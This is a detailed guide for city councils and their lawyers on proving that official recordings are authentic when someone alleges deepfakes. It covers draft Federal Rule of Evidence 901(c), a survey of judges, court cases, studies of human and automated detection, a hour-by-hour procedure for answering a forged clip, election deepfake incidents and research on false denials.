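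According to the committee's draft note, the standard is higher because anyone can now make deepfakes cheaply and jurors find them harder to detect. The note adds that a witness who knows the speaker will not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because a good fake can fool that witness too. Applying that standard could have changed the result in *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), where a federal court in Virginia accepted a recorded phone call on the word of someone who knew the defendant's voice, although the defendant called the recording a deepfake.

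The draft also covers items offered under Rule 902, which includes certified copies of public records and official publications. A seal or a clerk's certificate would no longer be enough to authenticate an item once the opponent had produced evidence of fabrication. This would help Mississippi if someone offered the fake advisory as a sealed state document. It also means Reyes's certificate might not be enough to authenticate the council recording.

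### Dunn says the recording is fake

Suppose the draft were in force when Dunn's lawsuit came to trial. He claims that someone used AI to replace Councillor Hale's threat with the longer, harmless sentence that the jury would hear on the city's recording. Whether the city must provide more than its usual certificate depends on the evidence he can offer.

| Dunn's evidence | Would it meet the first step? |
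|---|---|
| His lawyer's remark that anyone can fake a voice | No |
| His sworn statement that Hale said something else | Uncertain |
| His phone clip, with different words at the same moment | Probably |
| An expert who finds signs of synthetic speech in that passage | Almost certainly |

The committee's leaders disagreed about the second row. According to the minutes attached to his report, Judge Jesse Furman, the chair, suggested that a defendant could make the showing fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Daniel Capra, the reporter, replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If Furman is right, the first step will filter out lazy claims but will not stop anyone who is willing to lie under oath.

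The city should therefore prepare for the second step in every case. Its best evidence is the 21:51 timestamp and the hash sent to every councillor's inbox that evening. A forger would have had to realize within eleven minutes of the meeting's end that this remark would lead to a lawsuit, and then alter the sound and picture to match. The copy on the county's server and the memories of people who were in the room also help. The judge can consider all of this, including the custody log, because the rules of evidence mostly don't bind a judge who is deciding whether to admit an exhibit.

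### Fakes that the draft would miss

The draft applies only to generative AI, so it leaves out several threats to council records. The old low standard still applies if a technician cuts forty seconds from a debate with ordinary editing software, if a forger pastes a council crest onto a letter by hand, or if an impostor plays back pieces of a real interview, as the caller who posed as Kyiv's mayor probably did.

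UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* records that in November 2024 the committee considered an earlier, broader version of the rule, covering "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence". Capra defends the narrower wording, arguing that other fakes are easier to detect and that a wider rule would burden parties who had only used AI to sharpen a security video. At the May meeting, Furman wondered whether a rule on all fakery would be simpler because it would not need to define generative AI.

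The wider rule would suit public records better. Someone can often show that a recording is false without knowing how it was made, for example by proving that the person was elsewhere or the meeting never took place. On a literal reading of the draft, that might not be enough, because the opponent has to produce evidence that generative AI was used to make the recording. A sensible judge would probably infer AI from a realistic video of an event that never happened, but the opponent shouldn't have to depend on that inference.

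### What 931 judges said

To find out whether courts needed a rule, the committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to survey judges. In January 2026 the center invited district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialist courts, to take part. The agenda book has the results from the 931 who replied, 45 per cent of those invited.

Only 15 had encountered a claim that a video, photograph or recording was a deepfake, and ten of these had encountered just one. Even this overstates the number of real disputes about AI. The researchers could trace four of the cases. In the first, the challenger's expert report arrived too late, so the court's order barely addresses the merits. The second concerned a zoomed-in clip of footage already in evidence. For the third, they found no sign of the dispute in the court's files. The fourth involved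 a proven fabrication, described below, though nobody has shown that the fabricator used AI.

The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody noticed. It also left out state courts, which hear family cases and many disputes about councils. Judge Erica Yew of the Santa Clara County Superior Court in California told NBC News that she knew of no place where courts could report fake evidence, and that she thought such evidence was much more common than public reports suggest.

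Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 745 of 905 (82 per cent) would require the challenger to show something before they looked further. The researchers sorted the judges' 679 descriptions of what they would require by the minimum each judge would accept.

| Least the judge would accept | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence, such as an affidavit | 283 | 42% |
| A good reason for suspicion | 240 | 35% |
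| Expert evidence | 22 | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 17 | 3% |
| More information from the proponent | 26 | 4% |
| Depends on the case | 41 | 6% |
| Unsure | 36 | 5% |
| Other | 14 | 2% |

The second row matters most for draft Rule 901(c). About a third of these judges would act on a persuasive reason without any evidence, which is less than the draft would demand. With those judges, the draft would make an inquiry into a suspicious exhibit harder to start, though easier to win. A lawyer who brings both a specific reason and an affidavit should satisfy roughly three-quarters of the judges who answered.

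Judges who had never faced a claim that an exhibit was fake favoured amending the rules by 487 to 402, while those who had faced one opposed it by 10 to 5. Fifteen judges are too few to prove much, but their answers fit the view that courts can cope for now.

### Fakes that reached the authorities

The most serious case the survey found was *United States v. Hernandez*, in which a confidential informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the case against that person dismissed without giving a reason in the court's files. The facts came out in open court only in January 2026, when a federal judge in Texas sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

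Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that AI produced the material, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught it. Some discussions of the case treat the material as a deepfake anyway. The case shows how widely a fabrication can spread, whatever tool made it.

Draft Rule 901(c) would not have helped the innocent person, because most rules of evidence don't apply before a grand jury and the case ended without a trial. The rule also wouldn't help when a city acts on a recording outside court. If a resident sends a clip of a council employee taking cash and the city suspends the employee, no judge has checked the clip. Before suspending the employee, the city should ask for the original file and the phone that recorded it.

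In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski herself detected that the plaintiffs had filed fake videos of a real witness. She compared them with a genuine video of the same person and found a monotone voice, missing pauses and lips that did not match the words. The metadata (descriptive data stored in a file) of one video listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the plaintiffs' account required features found only on an iPhone 15 or later. She dismissed their case as a sanction.

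Capra said the deepfake was apparently "one of the worst deepfakes ever", so the case is weak evidence that judges can spot good ones. Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to test them. The metadata is more instructive, because a forger can improve lip movements more easily than he can make every detail of a file agree with his story. But forgers can also edit metadata, so a consistent file isn't necessarily genuine.

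### Claims of fakery with little or nothing behind them

In the recent cases Capra collected, unsupported claims of fakery outnumber proven fakes. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defence lawyers have begun using the "deepfake defense" to discredit legitimate evidence, and that the Center knows of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence.

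In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had sued over an altercation with casino security in Las Vegas claimed that someone had inserted fake speech into police body-camera and casino footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video that he said could not occur naturally. The police department's systems administrator swore that the department could not add sound or pictures to the original, and an analyst for the casino's side found the casino's files authentic. The judge also watched the footage, saw no evidence of alteration, and rejected the claim.

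Answering the objection to one jolt took two witnesses and a viewing by the judge. The man had at least identified something specific, which a third of the surveyed judges might have accepted as a reason to look. The administrator's statement also did not rule out tampering, because someone could have altered an exported copy with other software. A hash from the day of the recording would have given the police a better answer.

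Courts have been less consistent about what juries may hear. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court upheld the use of a video in a sexual abuse prosecution because the defendant offered only "bare conjecture" that it was a deepfake. He had still argued at trial that the video was fake. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a federal judge in California refused to let a defendant inspect wiretap equipment for signs of AI fabrication, but left him free to argue fabrication to the jury.

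The committee's draft note identifies two existing ways to stop arguments that have no basis:

- Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude a general demonstration of how easy fakery is. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake text messages, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case.
- Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer claimed without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". A federal court in New York set aside the judgment for the defence.

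The false denial in *Lee* should make city attorneys careful about their own claims that an exhibit is fake. A city that blames AI for an embarrassing phone video without evidence could win at trial and then have the verdict set aside.

New York's highest court has been much more receptive to claims of fakery. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family court case, it held 4–3 that videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child had not been properly authenticated. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority thought this proved little, since forgers build fakes from pictures of real places. The majority also pointed to the technical skill of a person who had held the files.

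Judge Madeline Singas, in dissent, said the majority had no evidence that this person made a deepfake, and contrasted the majority's approach with the committee's draft. Her objection is partly persuasive, because if technical skill is enough to cast doubt, an opponent can attack almost any recording that an IT department has stored. But the majority was right about matching details. A forger can copy the council chamber from any published meeting, so a witness who says "that's our chamber" has identified only the room. In New York, a city should lead with a witness who remembers the event and proof of who held the file.

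### What people can tell by looking

The low threshold in Rule 901 leaves jurors to sort real exhibits from fake ones. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance.

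| Medium | Accuracy | Typical mistake | What this could mean for a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting fakes | People believe an invented photograph of a councillor |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting fakes | People believe a cloned voice |
| Video | Below chance | Rejecting genuine items | People doubt the meeting recording |
| Text | Below chance | Rejecting genuine items | People doubt the minutes |

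A council's own records are mostly video and text, the two media in which people were too ready to call genuine items fake. Jurors may therefore be partly inclined to believe a councillor who falsely blames AI for a real recording. With a forged audio clip, they may instead accept the clip as real even though the councillor truthfully denies it.

Legal training made no difference. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide, because they were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Doing the task lowered their confidence, but the size of the drop had little relation to how badly each participant had done.

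The study's participants judged only the items themselves, whereas a juror also hears who made a recording and where it has been since, so the study doesn't show that trials get authenticity wrong half the time. But if people classify a type of exhibit no better than chance, looking at it gives a juror no reason to change their mind about whether it is real. The juror then has to rely on the witness and the file's history, and a judge could admit that evidence with very little scrutiny under the present rule.

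The study found no sign that people with legal training had an advantage, which weakens one argument for draft Rule 901(c). Capra expects judges to do better than jurors because they see many cases and will learn, though few of the legally trained participants can have had much practice with deepfakes yet. The draft would still help, because a higher standard of proof favours a party who can explain where a file came from, even if the judge can't see any difference between real and fake files.

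Wang and his colleagues propose changing the first step so that the opponent would need only a specific reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the item. This is close to what a third of the surveyed judges would accept. The proponent would then have to prove authenticity as in the committee's draft. Judges would routinely consider technical screening, provenance, custody and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive. Proving authenticity would be a small burden for a city with a good log, but a much heavier one for a resident with an old phone clip and no money for an expert.

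### Where the draft stands

The committee discussed Rule 901(c) in May 2026 but did not send it out for public comment, so U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) leaves it out. Furman reported that the committee wanted to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first, and that courts had seen few examples so far. The committee is keeping the draft ready in case that changes.

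The next meeting was in Boston on 15 October, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ, a group of civil defence lawyers, describes the symposium planned for that month as a chance to ask whether the two AI rules, 707 and 901(c), are necessary. A day later, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported a warning from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could challenge American courts.

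Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking, despite examples of AI's risks. It is unclear whether the committee has formally decided anything. If the committee approved the draft rule in spring 2027, the rule would usually take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, so lawyers should plan on the existing rules for at least three years.

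The case for waiting is stronger than it appears from the companies' warning. Committee members pointed out that forgery is old, that knowingly offering a fake is a crime, and that judges already deal with disputed signatures. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools they needed, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. Ed Cheng, a law professor whose essay is in the agenda book, expects jurors to stop trusting pictures on their own and rely instead on the person who vouches for them.

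Capra answers that many juries would be fooled while they learned, and that general distrust would hurt genuine and fake exhibits equally. The second answer is better. A city's recording of a real meeting should not lose value because other people's videos are unreliable, and a rule based on each file's history protects it.

The Justice Department objected to the rule mostly on practical grounds. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the rule might encourage deepfake claims and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. She also expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from giving notice before trial, and she asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at which device the item came from and whether it fits with the genuine items around it, but this works only for someone who can examine the device.

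### When the custodian holds all the evidence

That last problem has already caused great harm without AI. Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. When it reported a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran the branch for theft or false accounting.

Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, a party in an English criminal trial had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Post Office branch managers could seldom produce such evidence, because the error records were held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon accounting system. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch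 accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), and an act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

Horizon's printouts really did come from Horizon, so neither draft Rule 901(c) nor a hash would have exposed their errors. But the draft has a similar weakness, because it requires the opponent to produce evidence first even when the other side holds all of it. Dunn can't show that someone altered the city's recording unless he can see the access log. Kenya's Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 2017 by shifting the burden to the electoral commission, which had ignored an order to open its servers. A city that wants a fair result should give him the certificate, an exact copy of the file, the custody log and the access log before he asks.

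Kenya's next presidential election shows how openness helps the custodian. In August 2022 the commission declared that William Ruto had narrowly beaten Raila Odinga, and Odinga again challenged the result. This time the commission had posted images of the polling stations' result forms on a public website, so anyone could add up the votes. Supporters of the challenge filed computer logs that they said showed hackers intercepting and changing the forms.

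In *Odinga v Ruto* (2022), Kenya's Supreme Court ordered a supervised examination of the electoral commission's system and a recount at selected polling stations. It found that some of the logs presented as evidence came from the 2017 election and that others were forged. It found no significant differences between the forms on the commission's website and the paper originals, and unanimously upheld Ruto's win. Because the commission had opened its records, the false material could be identified by comparing it with the real logs and forms.

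### Answer the challenge

When someone calls the city's recording a fake in a lawsuit, the city attorney can take these steps under the present rules.

1. Ask which seconds of the recording the challenge concerns and what evidence supports it. Raise this at the first pretrial conference, so that the judge can set a deadline well before trial.
2. Suspend deletion, and set aside the recorder as well as the file. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article is in the agenda book, considers examining the source device the only method that consistently settles serious disputes. On a council's recorder, an examiner can check whether the disputed file fits with the recordings made before and after it.
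3. Prepare answers to the questions in a guide for judges from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute: where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it, and what corroborates it. The custody log should answer the first three. For the fourth, look for residents' phone recordings and copies held outside the council.
4. Don't build the case on detection software. A tool may report that a video is "86 per cent" likely to be fake without considering whether compression caused the result. If an expert runs one anyway, give them the master file and not the access copy.
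5. Ask the judge to exclude general talk about deepfakes unless the other side connects it to this recording, and cite *Peterson* and *Lee*.

If the city challenges an exhibit, it should follow the rules it wants others to follow. It should request the original file and the device, compare the clip with the official recording of the same moment, and get a sworn statement from the person shown. If the recording turns out to be genuine, the attorney should drop the challenge at once.

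## Answer a forged clip or a false denial in public

A city has months to prepare evidence for a lawsuit, but only a few hours to answer a forged clip or a false denial in public, where no judge will keep unsupported claims out. Both raise the question of whether the official recording contains the disputed words, so a council can use one procedure for both. It should adopt that procedure before anyone knows which politician the answer will help.

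### The first day, hour by hour

Suppose that at 09:00 on 20 October 2026 a resident sends Reyes, the clerk in the earlier example, a 20-second clip from social media. In it, Councillor Abbott appears to say at the 6 October meeting that building permits go to people who donate to his campaign.

1. 09:00, save the clip. Reyes downloads the video, hashes the file, and notes the web address, the account name, the time and the number of views. She does this before anyone reports the post, because the platform may delete it.
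2. 09:20, publish a holding notice. Chen, in communications, writes on the council's website that the council is comparing the clip with its recording and will publish the result there by noon. The notice doesn't call the clip fake, because nobody has checked yet.
3. 09:30, find the meeting. The caption may give the wrong date, so Reyes uses the agenda, the seating and people's clothes to work out which meeting the clip shows or imitates.
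4. 10:00, compare the clip with the master file. Reyes recomputes the master's hash first, to make sure her copy is the one from that night. She searches the caption file for the words, then watches the passage and several minutes on either side, because automatic captions contain mistakes. Okafor, in IT, watches it separately and writes down the words before they compare notes.
5. 11:00, publish the matching passage with its hash and a short finding.
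6. 11:30, tell other people. Chen sends the link to reporters and to councillors of every party, and reports the post to the platform. Reyes calls the police if the clip involves a threat, a fraud or an election. In the United States, police can require a platform to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they seek a court order.
7. 17:00, finish the log. It should record who decided what and when, the hash of the saved clip, and every notice the council published.

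The comparison in step 4 can have several results, and each one supports a different statement.

| What Reyes finds | What the council can say |
|---|---|
| The words are in the master file | The clip is genuine, and here is the longer passage |
| The pictures match, but the words differ | Someone altered the clip |
| Nothing in the recording matches | The clip does not come from our recording of this meeting |
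| The master file fails its hash check | We are checking our other copies, and will not make a finding until we have |

The third finding is weaker than it looks because a resident may have filmed something the council's cameras missed, during a break or from a different angle.

A one-minute extract that Reyes cuts on 20 October has its own hash, so nobody can check it against a hash saved on 6 October. If the council published a root for ten-second segments that night, she can release the original segments. The passage from 0:48:20 to 0:49:20 is segments 291 to 296, about 37.5 megabytes, and anyone can check them against the root. Otherwise she has to offer the whole master file for download along with the extract. Most people will only watch the passage, so she should also post a version that plays on a phone.

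The finding might read:

> The clip does not match our recording of the meeting on 6 October. It uses pictures from that meeting, but the words are different. Our unedited recording of the same minute is below, with a transcript and a link to the whole meeting. We do not know who made the clip or how.

The last sentence keeps the council from claiming too much. If the council calls the clip "AI-generated" and someone later shows that an impressionist recorded the voice, its statement will be false even though the clip was fake.

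The finding should describe the forged clip in words rather than replay it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers recognised them as fake. The damage was mostly temporary, but a second viewing made it worse among American participants.

### Who decides

Reyes should decide what the recording contains, and Chen should decide how to word the notice. The city attorney can have a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, to object on legal grounds such as privacy. Abbott should give his account early, because he may remember where the pictures came from, but he should not approve the finding. If the clip shows the clerk, then her deputy or the county archivist should do the comparison.

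The council should adopt these roles by a public vote, so that both sides have accepted the rule before a clip embarrasses one of them. A forged clip can appear at any time, so at least two people need to be able to open the master file on weekends.

If Abbott said the words and then blames AI, the steps are the same. The council publishes the passage and says the words are in its recording. It should not call him a liar, because he may have forgotten, and the clerk cannot establish his motives.

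### How quickly others have answered

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the American presidential election, a video spread on X that seemed to show a man in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Donald Trump. The county's election board rebutted it within hours, without needing a forgery detector, by pointing out that the envelopes and other materials were not the ones it used. The county's Republican committee also called the video fake, which probably mattered more to Trump's supporters than anything the board could have published. The next day, federal agencies attributed the video to Russian influence operators.

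In January 2024 people shared an audio clip in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. His union said early on that AI had produced it, but he went on leave and police had to watch his house. Police did not announce until 25 April, about fourteen weeks later, that forensic analysts had found signs of AI and of later editing. They arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. He later accepted a conviction for disrupting the school, though he did not admit guilt, and received four months in jail.

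The two cases differ mainly in whether investigators had something genuine to compare the item with. Bucks County had real envelopes, but the private conversation in the Baltimore County clip never took place, so no genuine recording existed and the county had to wait for people to analyse the audio.

Close to a vote, even a day can be too long to take to respond. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, audio appeared in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka and a journalist, Monika Tódová, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both quickly said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. But the clip appeared during the country's pre-election silence, when the media and politicians had much less freedom to respond. Šimečka's party lost by about five points. Nobody has shown that the audio caused the loss, and other explanations are at least as plausible.

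Two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, thousands of voters received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them to save their vote for November. In the last days of Ireland's October 2025 presidential campaign, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She said she was still a candidate, Meta removed the video, and she won with about 63 per cent of first-preference votes.

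| Case | Time left before the vote | First answer | What people could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2 days | Almost at once, from the people imitated | Very little, since the conversation was supposedly private |
| New Hampshire | 2 days | Next day, from the state attorney general | The voting rules |
| Bucks County | 12 days | Within hours, from the election board | The real envelopes |
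| Ireland | 3 days at most | Soon after it spread, from the candidate | Whether she was still running |

The New Hampshire and Irish fakes were easier to answer than the Slovak one because each made a claim about the election itself. An election office can say "you can vote on Tuesday and again in November" without analysing the voice. It should say that first, then explain the fake. It should also find out well before polling day what it is allowed to publish during any election silence period.

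Finding the culprit takes longer and may not lead to a conviction. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the New Hampshire call about a month after it went out. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him in June 2025.

### The November 2026 elections

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, counted more than 220 videos in the 2026 midterm campaign that used AI to fabricate at least some content. The Chinese state radio's news site, 央广网, reported the figure in *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026). The count includes open political attacks, such as an advertisement by a Republican candidate for governor of New York with invented lines for the governor and New York City's mayor, so it doesn't measure how many videos were meant to pass as real records.

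The fakes closest to an official record were often crude. On election day, 3 November, a post claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, all marked for Democrats. People shared it almost 10,000 times. The FBI told a reporter that it had carried out no election-related raid, and the pictures also contradicted the post. The vehicle bore the name of the Atlanta office, and the ballots came from San Francisco. The account described itself as comedy. As in Bucks County, the useful clues were facts about the objects shown. A forger has to know such facts, because better software alone won't get them right.

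A second rumour used screenshots that may well have been genuine. A Texan received a voting reminder for a man with the same name as his grandfather, who died in 2010, and concluded that his grandfather was still registered. No test of the screenshots could have shown that the reminder had gone to the wrong phone, but Harris County's voter roll listed a living voter of that name in his forties.

Forgers also used the names of local broadcasters. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises checks by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, including one on a fake report about the politician Troy Jackson, attributed to the television station WABI. The station's general manager said that WABI had not produced, aired or authorised it. Lead Stories also searched President Trump's account and an independent archive of his posts for a supposed victory post, and found no record of it. An independent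 archive lets a checker say with some confidence that a statement is not on record, which is the argument for a council's public register of statements.

Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that American intelligence blamed Russia for a campaign against Democratic candidates. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes other videos, also believed to be linked to Russia, that misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates. A council can do little about a foreign government, and attribution usually comes too late to help, so its notice should address the false claim and leave identifying the culprit to the agencies that can investigate.

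Seedorff (2026) reported in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* that Raman's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles filed ethics complaints in October against a super PAC over an AI voice that imitated her. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of a candidate.

### When no recording exists

Many damaging clips show a phone call, a car park or a bar, where the council made no recording. In other cases it has lawfully deleted the file. The council then has to say less, and it can still do some useful work:

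- Ask the person who posted the item for the original file, and ask who recorded it, where and on what device.
- Take a signed, specific statement from the official, covering where they were and who else was there.
- Ask those other people, starting with any who are not the official's allies.
- Look for the photograph or speech that a forger could have started from.
- Release any documents that bear on the claim, such as the mayor's emails in Gloucester.

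The public notice should separate what the official says from what the council knows. A notice could read, "The mayor says she did not say this. We have no recording of the conversation. We have asked the account that posted it for the original." This wording is accurate whether the clip is real or forged. If the council calls the clip fake with no evidence beyond her denial, it could turn out to be wrong.

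Two disputes from the autumn of 2026 show why the difference matters. On Thursday 3 December, VeniceIntel, an X account about crime in Los Angeles, posted a 23-second audio clip in which a voice like Mayor Karen Bass's says the city can afford to lose some gardeners and cooks because people crossing the border illegally will replace them. By Friday morning, the conservative site RedState had published *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners* (Weiss, 2026), which focused on her silence. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reported her reply that afternoon: "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated."

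MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) adds that John Alle, an activist who shared the clip, said multiple AI sources had verified it. The warning to residents from Bass's team did not identify the clip or its source, so residents could not tell which recording was fake. MyNewsLA's first sentence calls the clip fake, but at that point the only basis for this was the mayor's word.

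The other dispute concerns Bianca Motley Broom, the mayor of College Park, Georgia. On 6 September someone using the name Webster Wallace posted two pictures on a local Facebook page. One showed her chatting with a man in a hotel bar during a council retreat in January, and the other showed her kissing him. Williams (2026) reported in *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say* that the mayor believes the first is authentic and says AI produced the second.

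Brian Magerko, a professor of digital media at Georgia Tech, told Williams he was "99.99999%" certain that the kiss was fake, because everything and everyone else was in exactly the same position in both pictures. Arun Rai, who researches AI at Georgia State University, said it was hard to be certain without a forensic examination, but called the pairing of a real photo with a doubtful one a classic setup. Magerko's figure reflects his confidence, not a measured error rate, but his reason is good. Two real photographs of a busy bar would almost never match like that, so one picture was very probably made from the other. The match doesn't prove which came first, though the mayor's account is much more likely. The original file of the first photograph could settle the question.

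| | Los Angeles audio | College Park image |
|---|---|---|
| What the mayor says | Fake, and AI-generated | Fake, and AI-generated |
| Evidence for that, apart from her word | None in the reports of 4 December | The matching backgrounds, and Magerko's opinion |
| Evidence against it | Alle's claim that AI tools verified the clip | Nothing beyond the picture itself |
| Who made it | Not established | Not established |
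| What could settle it | The original file, and the rest of the conversation | The original bar photograph, and people who were there |

Fox LA reported that a named man says he recorded a call with Bass. If the clip comes from that call, the file on his device is the most important evidence in the dispute, and both sides should want an independent examiner to see it. If the clip doesn't come from that call, someone should say where it came from. Until then, the city can fairly report the mayor's denial, and reporters can say that nobody has proved either claim.

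In College Park, at least some of the witnesses are known, because Councillor Jamelle McKenzie told a meeting on 8 September that she and other city officials had been at the bar. She denies being behind the Wallace account, though she says she once sent it unrelated information about real estate. The legal options are poor. In the opinion column *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law*, Rhone (2026) points out that the state's law on AI-made intimate images probably doesn't cover a kiss, and that a defamation claim first has to identify who made or spread the picture.

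### Why a detector score should not be the main answer

Alle's claim about AI sources is weak evidence, and a detector score in the mayor's favour would not be much stronger. Abdiaziz Ahmed's team at the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, tested popular AI chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of them could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the items themselves. A resident who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real therefore learns very little.

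Specialised detectors do better, but they perform much worse on real-world material than in laboratory tests. The fullest public test is Deepfake-Eval-2024, released in March 2025, which contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people encountered online in 2024. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, open-source detectors scored 50 per cent lower on video, 48 per cent lower on audio and 45 per cent lower on images than on older benchmarks. A fall of that size takes a nearly perfect detector to about the level of guessing. Commercial tools did better, but fell short of human forensic analysts. The material is now two years old, and both detectors and generators have improved since.

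Spreading a clip online can also destroy evidence of forgery. 华声新闻's *如何发现隐藏在声音、视频背后的伪造痕迹？* (2026) describes a visit to a Chinese forensic institute, where an examiner showed a reporter a video meeting with three participants. The one who looked fake was real but badly filmed. The other two looked normal but had swapped faces, and viewing the video frame by frame showed that their eyes never closed completely when they blinked. The examiner said that online transmission can remove many of these traces. He also said that proving an item fake is fairly easy but proving it genuine is hard, because after trying every tool he can only report that he found no sign of forgery.

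No forensic test will certify that a council's genuine recordings are real, so the council has to rely on chain of custody. If it uses a detector to condemn a forgery, it will have trouble explaining why residents should ignore the same detector when it later flags a real meeting. Google's tool gave two different answers on the White House's altered photograph.

In 2024, New York's attorney general told voters to look for odd movement, lighting or sound. *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026) reports that the office's updated guide says sophisticated fakes may show none of these signs and detectors are not always accurate. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a leading digital forensics expert, has begun to doubt his own judgement.

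A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the recordings it flags. If 100 of 1,000 disputed recordings are fake, a detector that catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine recordings will flag 80 fakes and 90 genuine recordings, so fewer than half of its alarms are right. The real share of fakes among disputed recordings is unknown, and without it nobody can turn a detector's score into the probability that a recording is fake.

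Lead Stories used a detector sensibly in the WABI case. The tool rated the audio 99.1 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but Lead Stories also had the station's denial and a search that found no matching news reports. A council can do the same, and if it mentions the score at all, it can do so after citing the recording.

### Do false denials work?

Politicians were calling real recordings fake before generative AI became common. Jim Fouts, then mayor of Warren, Michigan, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such false claims help politicians.

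The researchers ran five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, and 3,467 watched a video. Everyone except a comparison group then saw a reply that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. Some replies said nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed the politician's opponents.

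| False reply | Gain in support after a text report | Gain after a video |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is real" | 0.17 standard deviations | No significant gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 standard deviations | None in 2021, 0.14 standard deviations in 2022 |

The gains from falsely denying a text report are modest but matter in politics. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who read a report with no reply said they would not support the politician, against 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false denial. The denial swayed even supporters of the other party. It also worked better than an apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly better than a plain "I didn't say it".

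False denials had mixed effects on belief in the scandal. In three of the experiments, they had no clear effect compared with silence. The fourth had no silent group, and belief was 0.33 standard deviations lower after a false denial than after an apology, probably because the apology confirmed the story. The fifth used a more direct question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35. Some people may therefore reward a politician for fighting back without accepting the denial.

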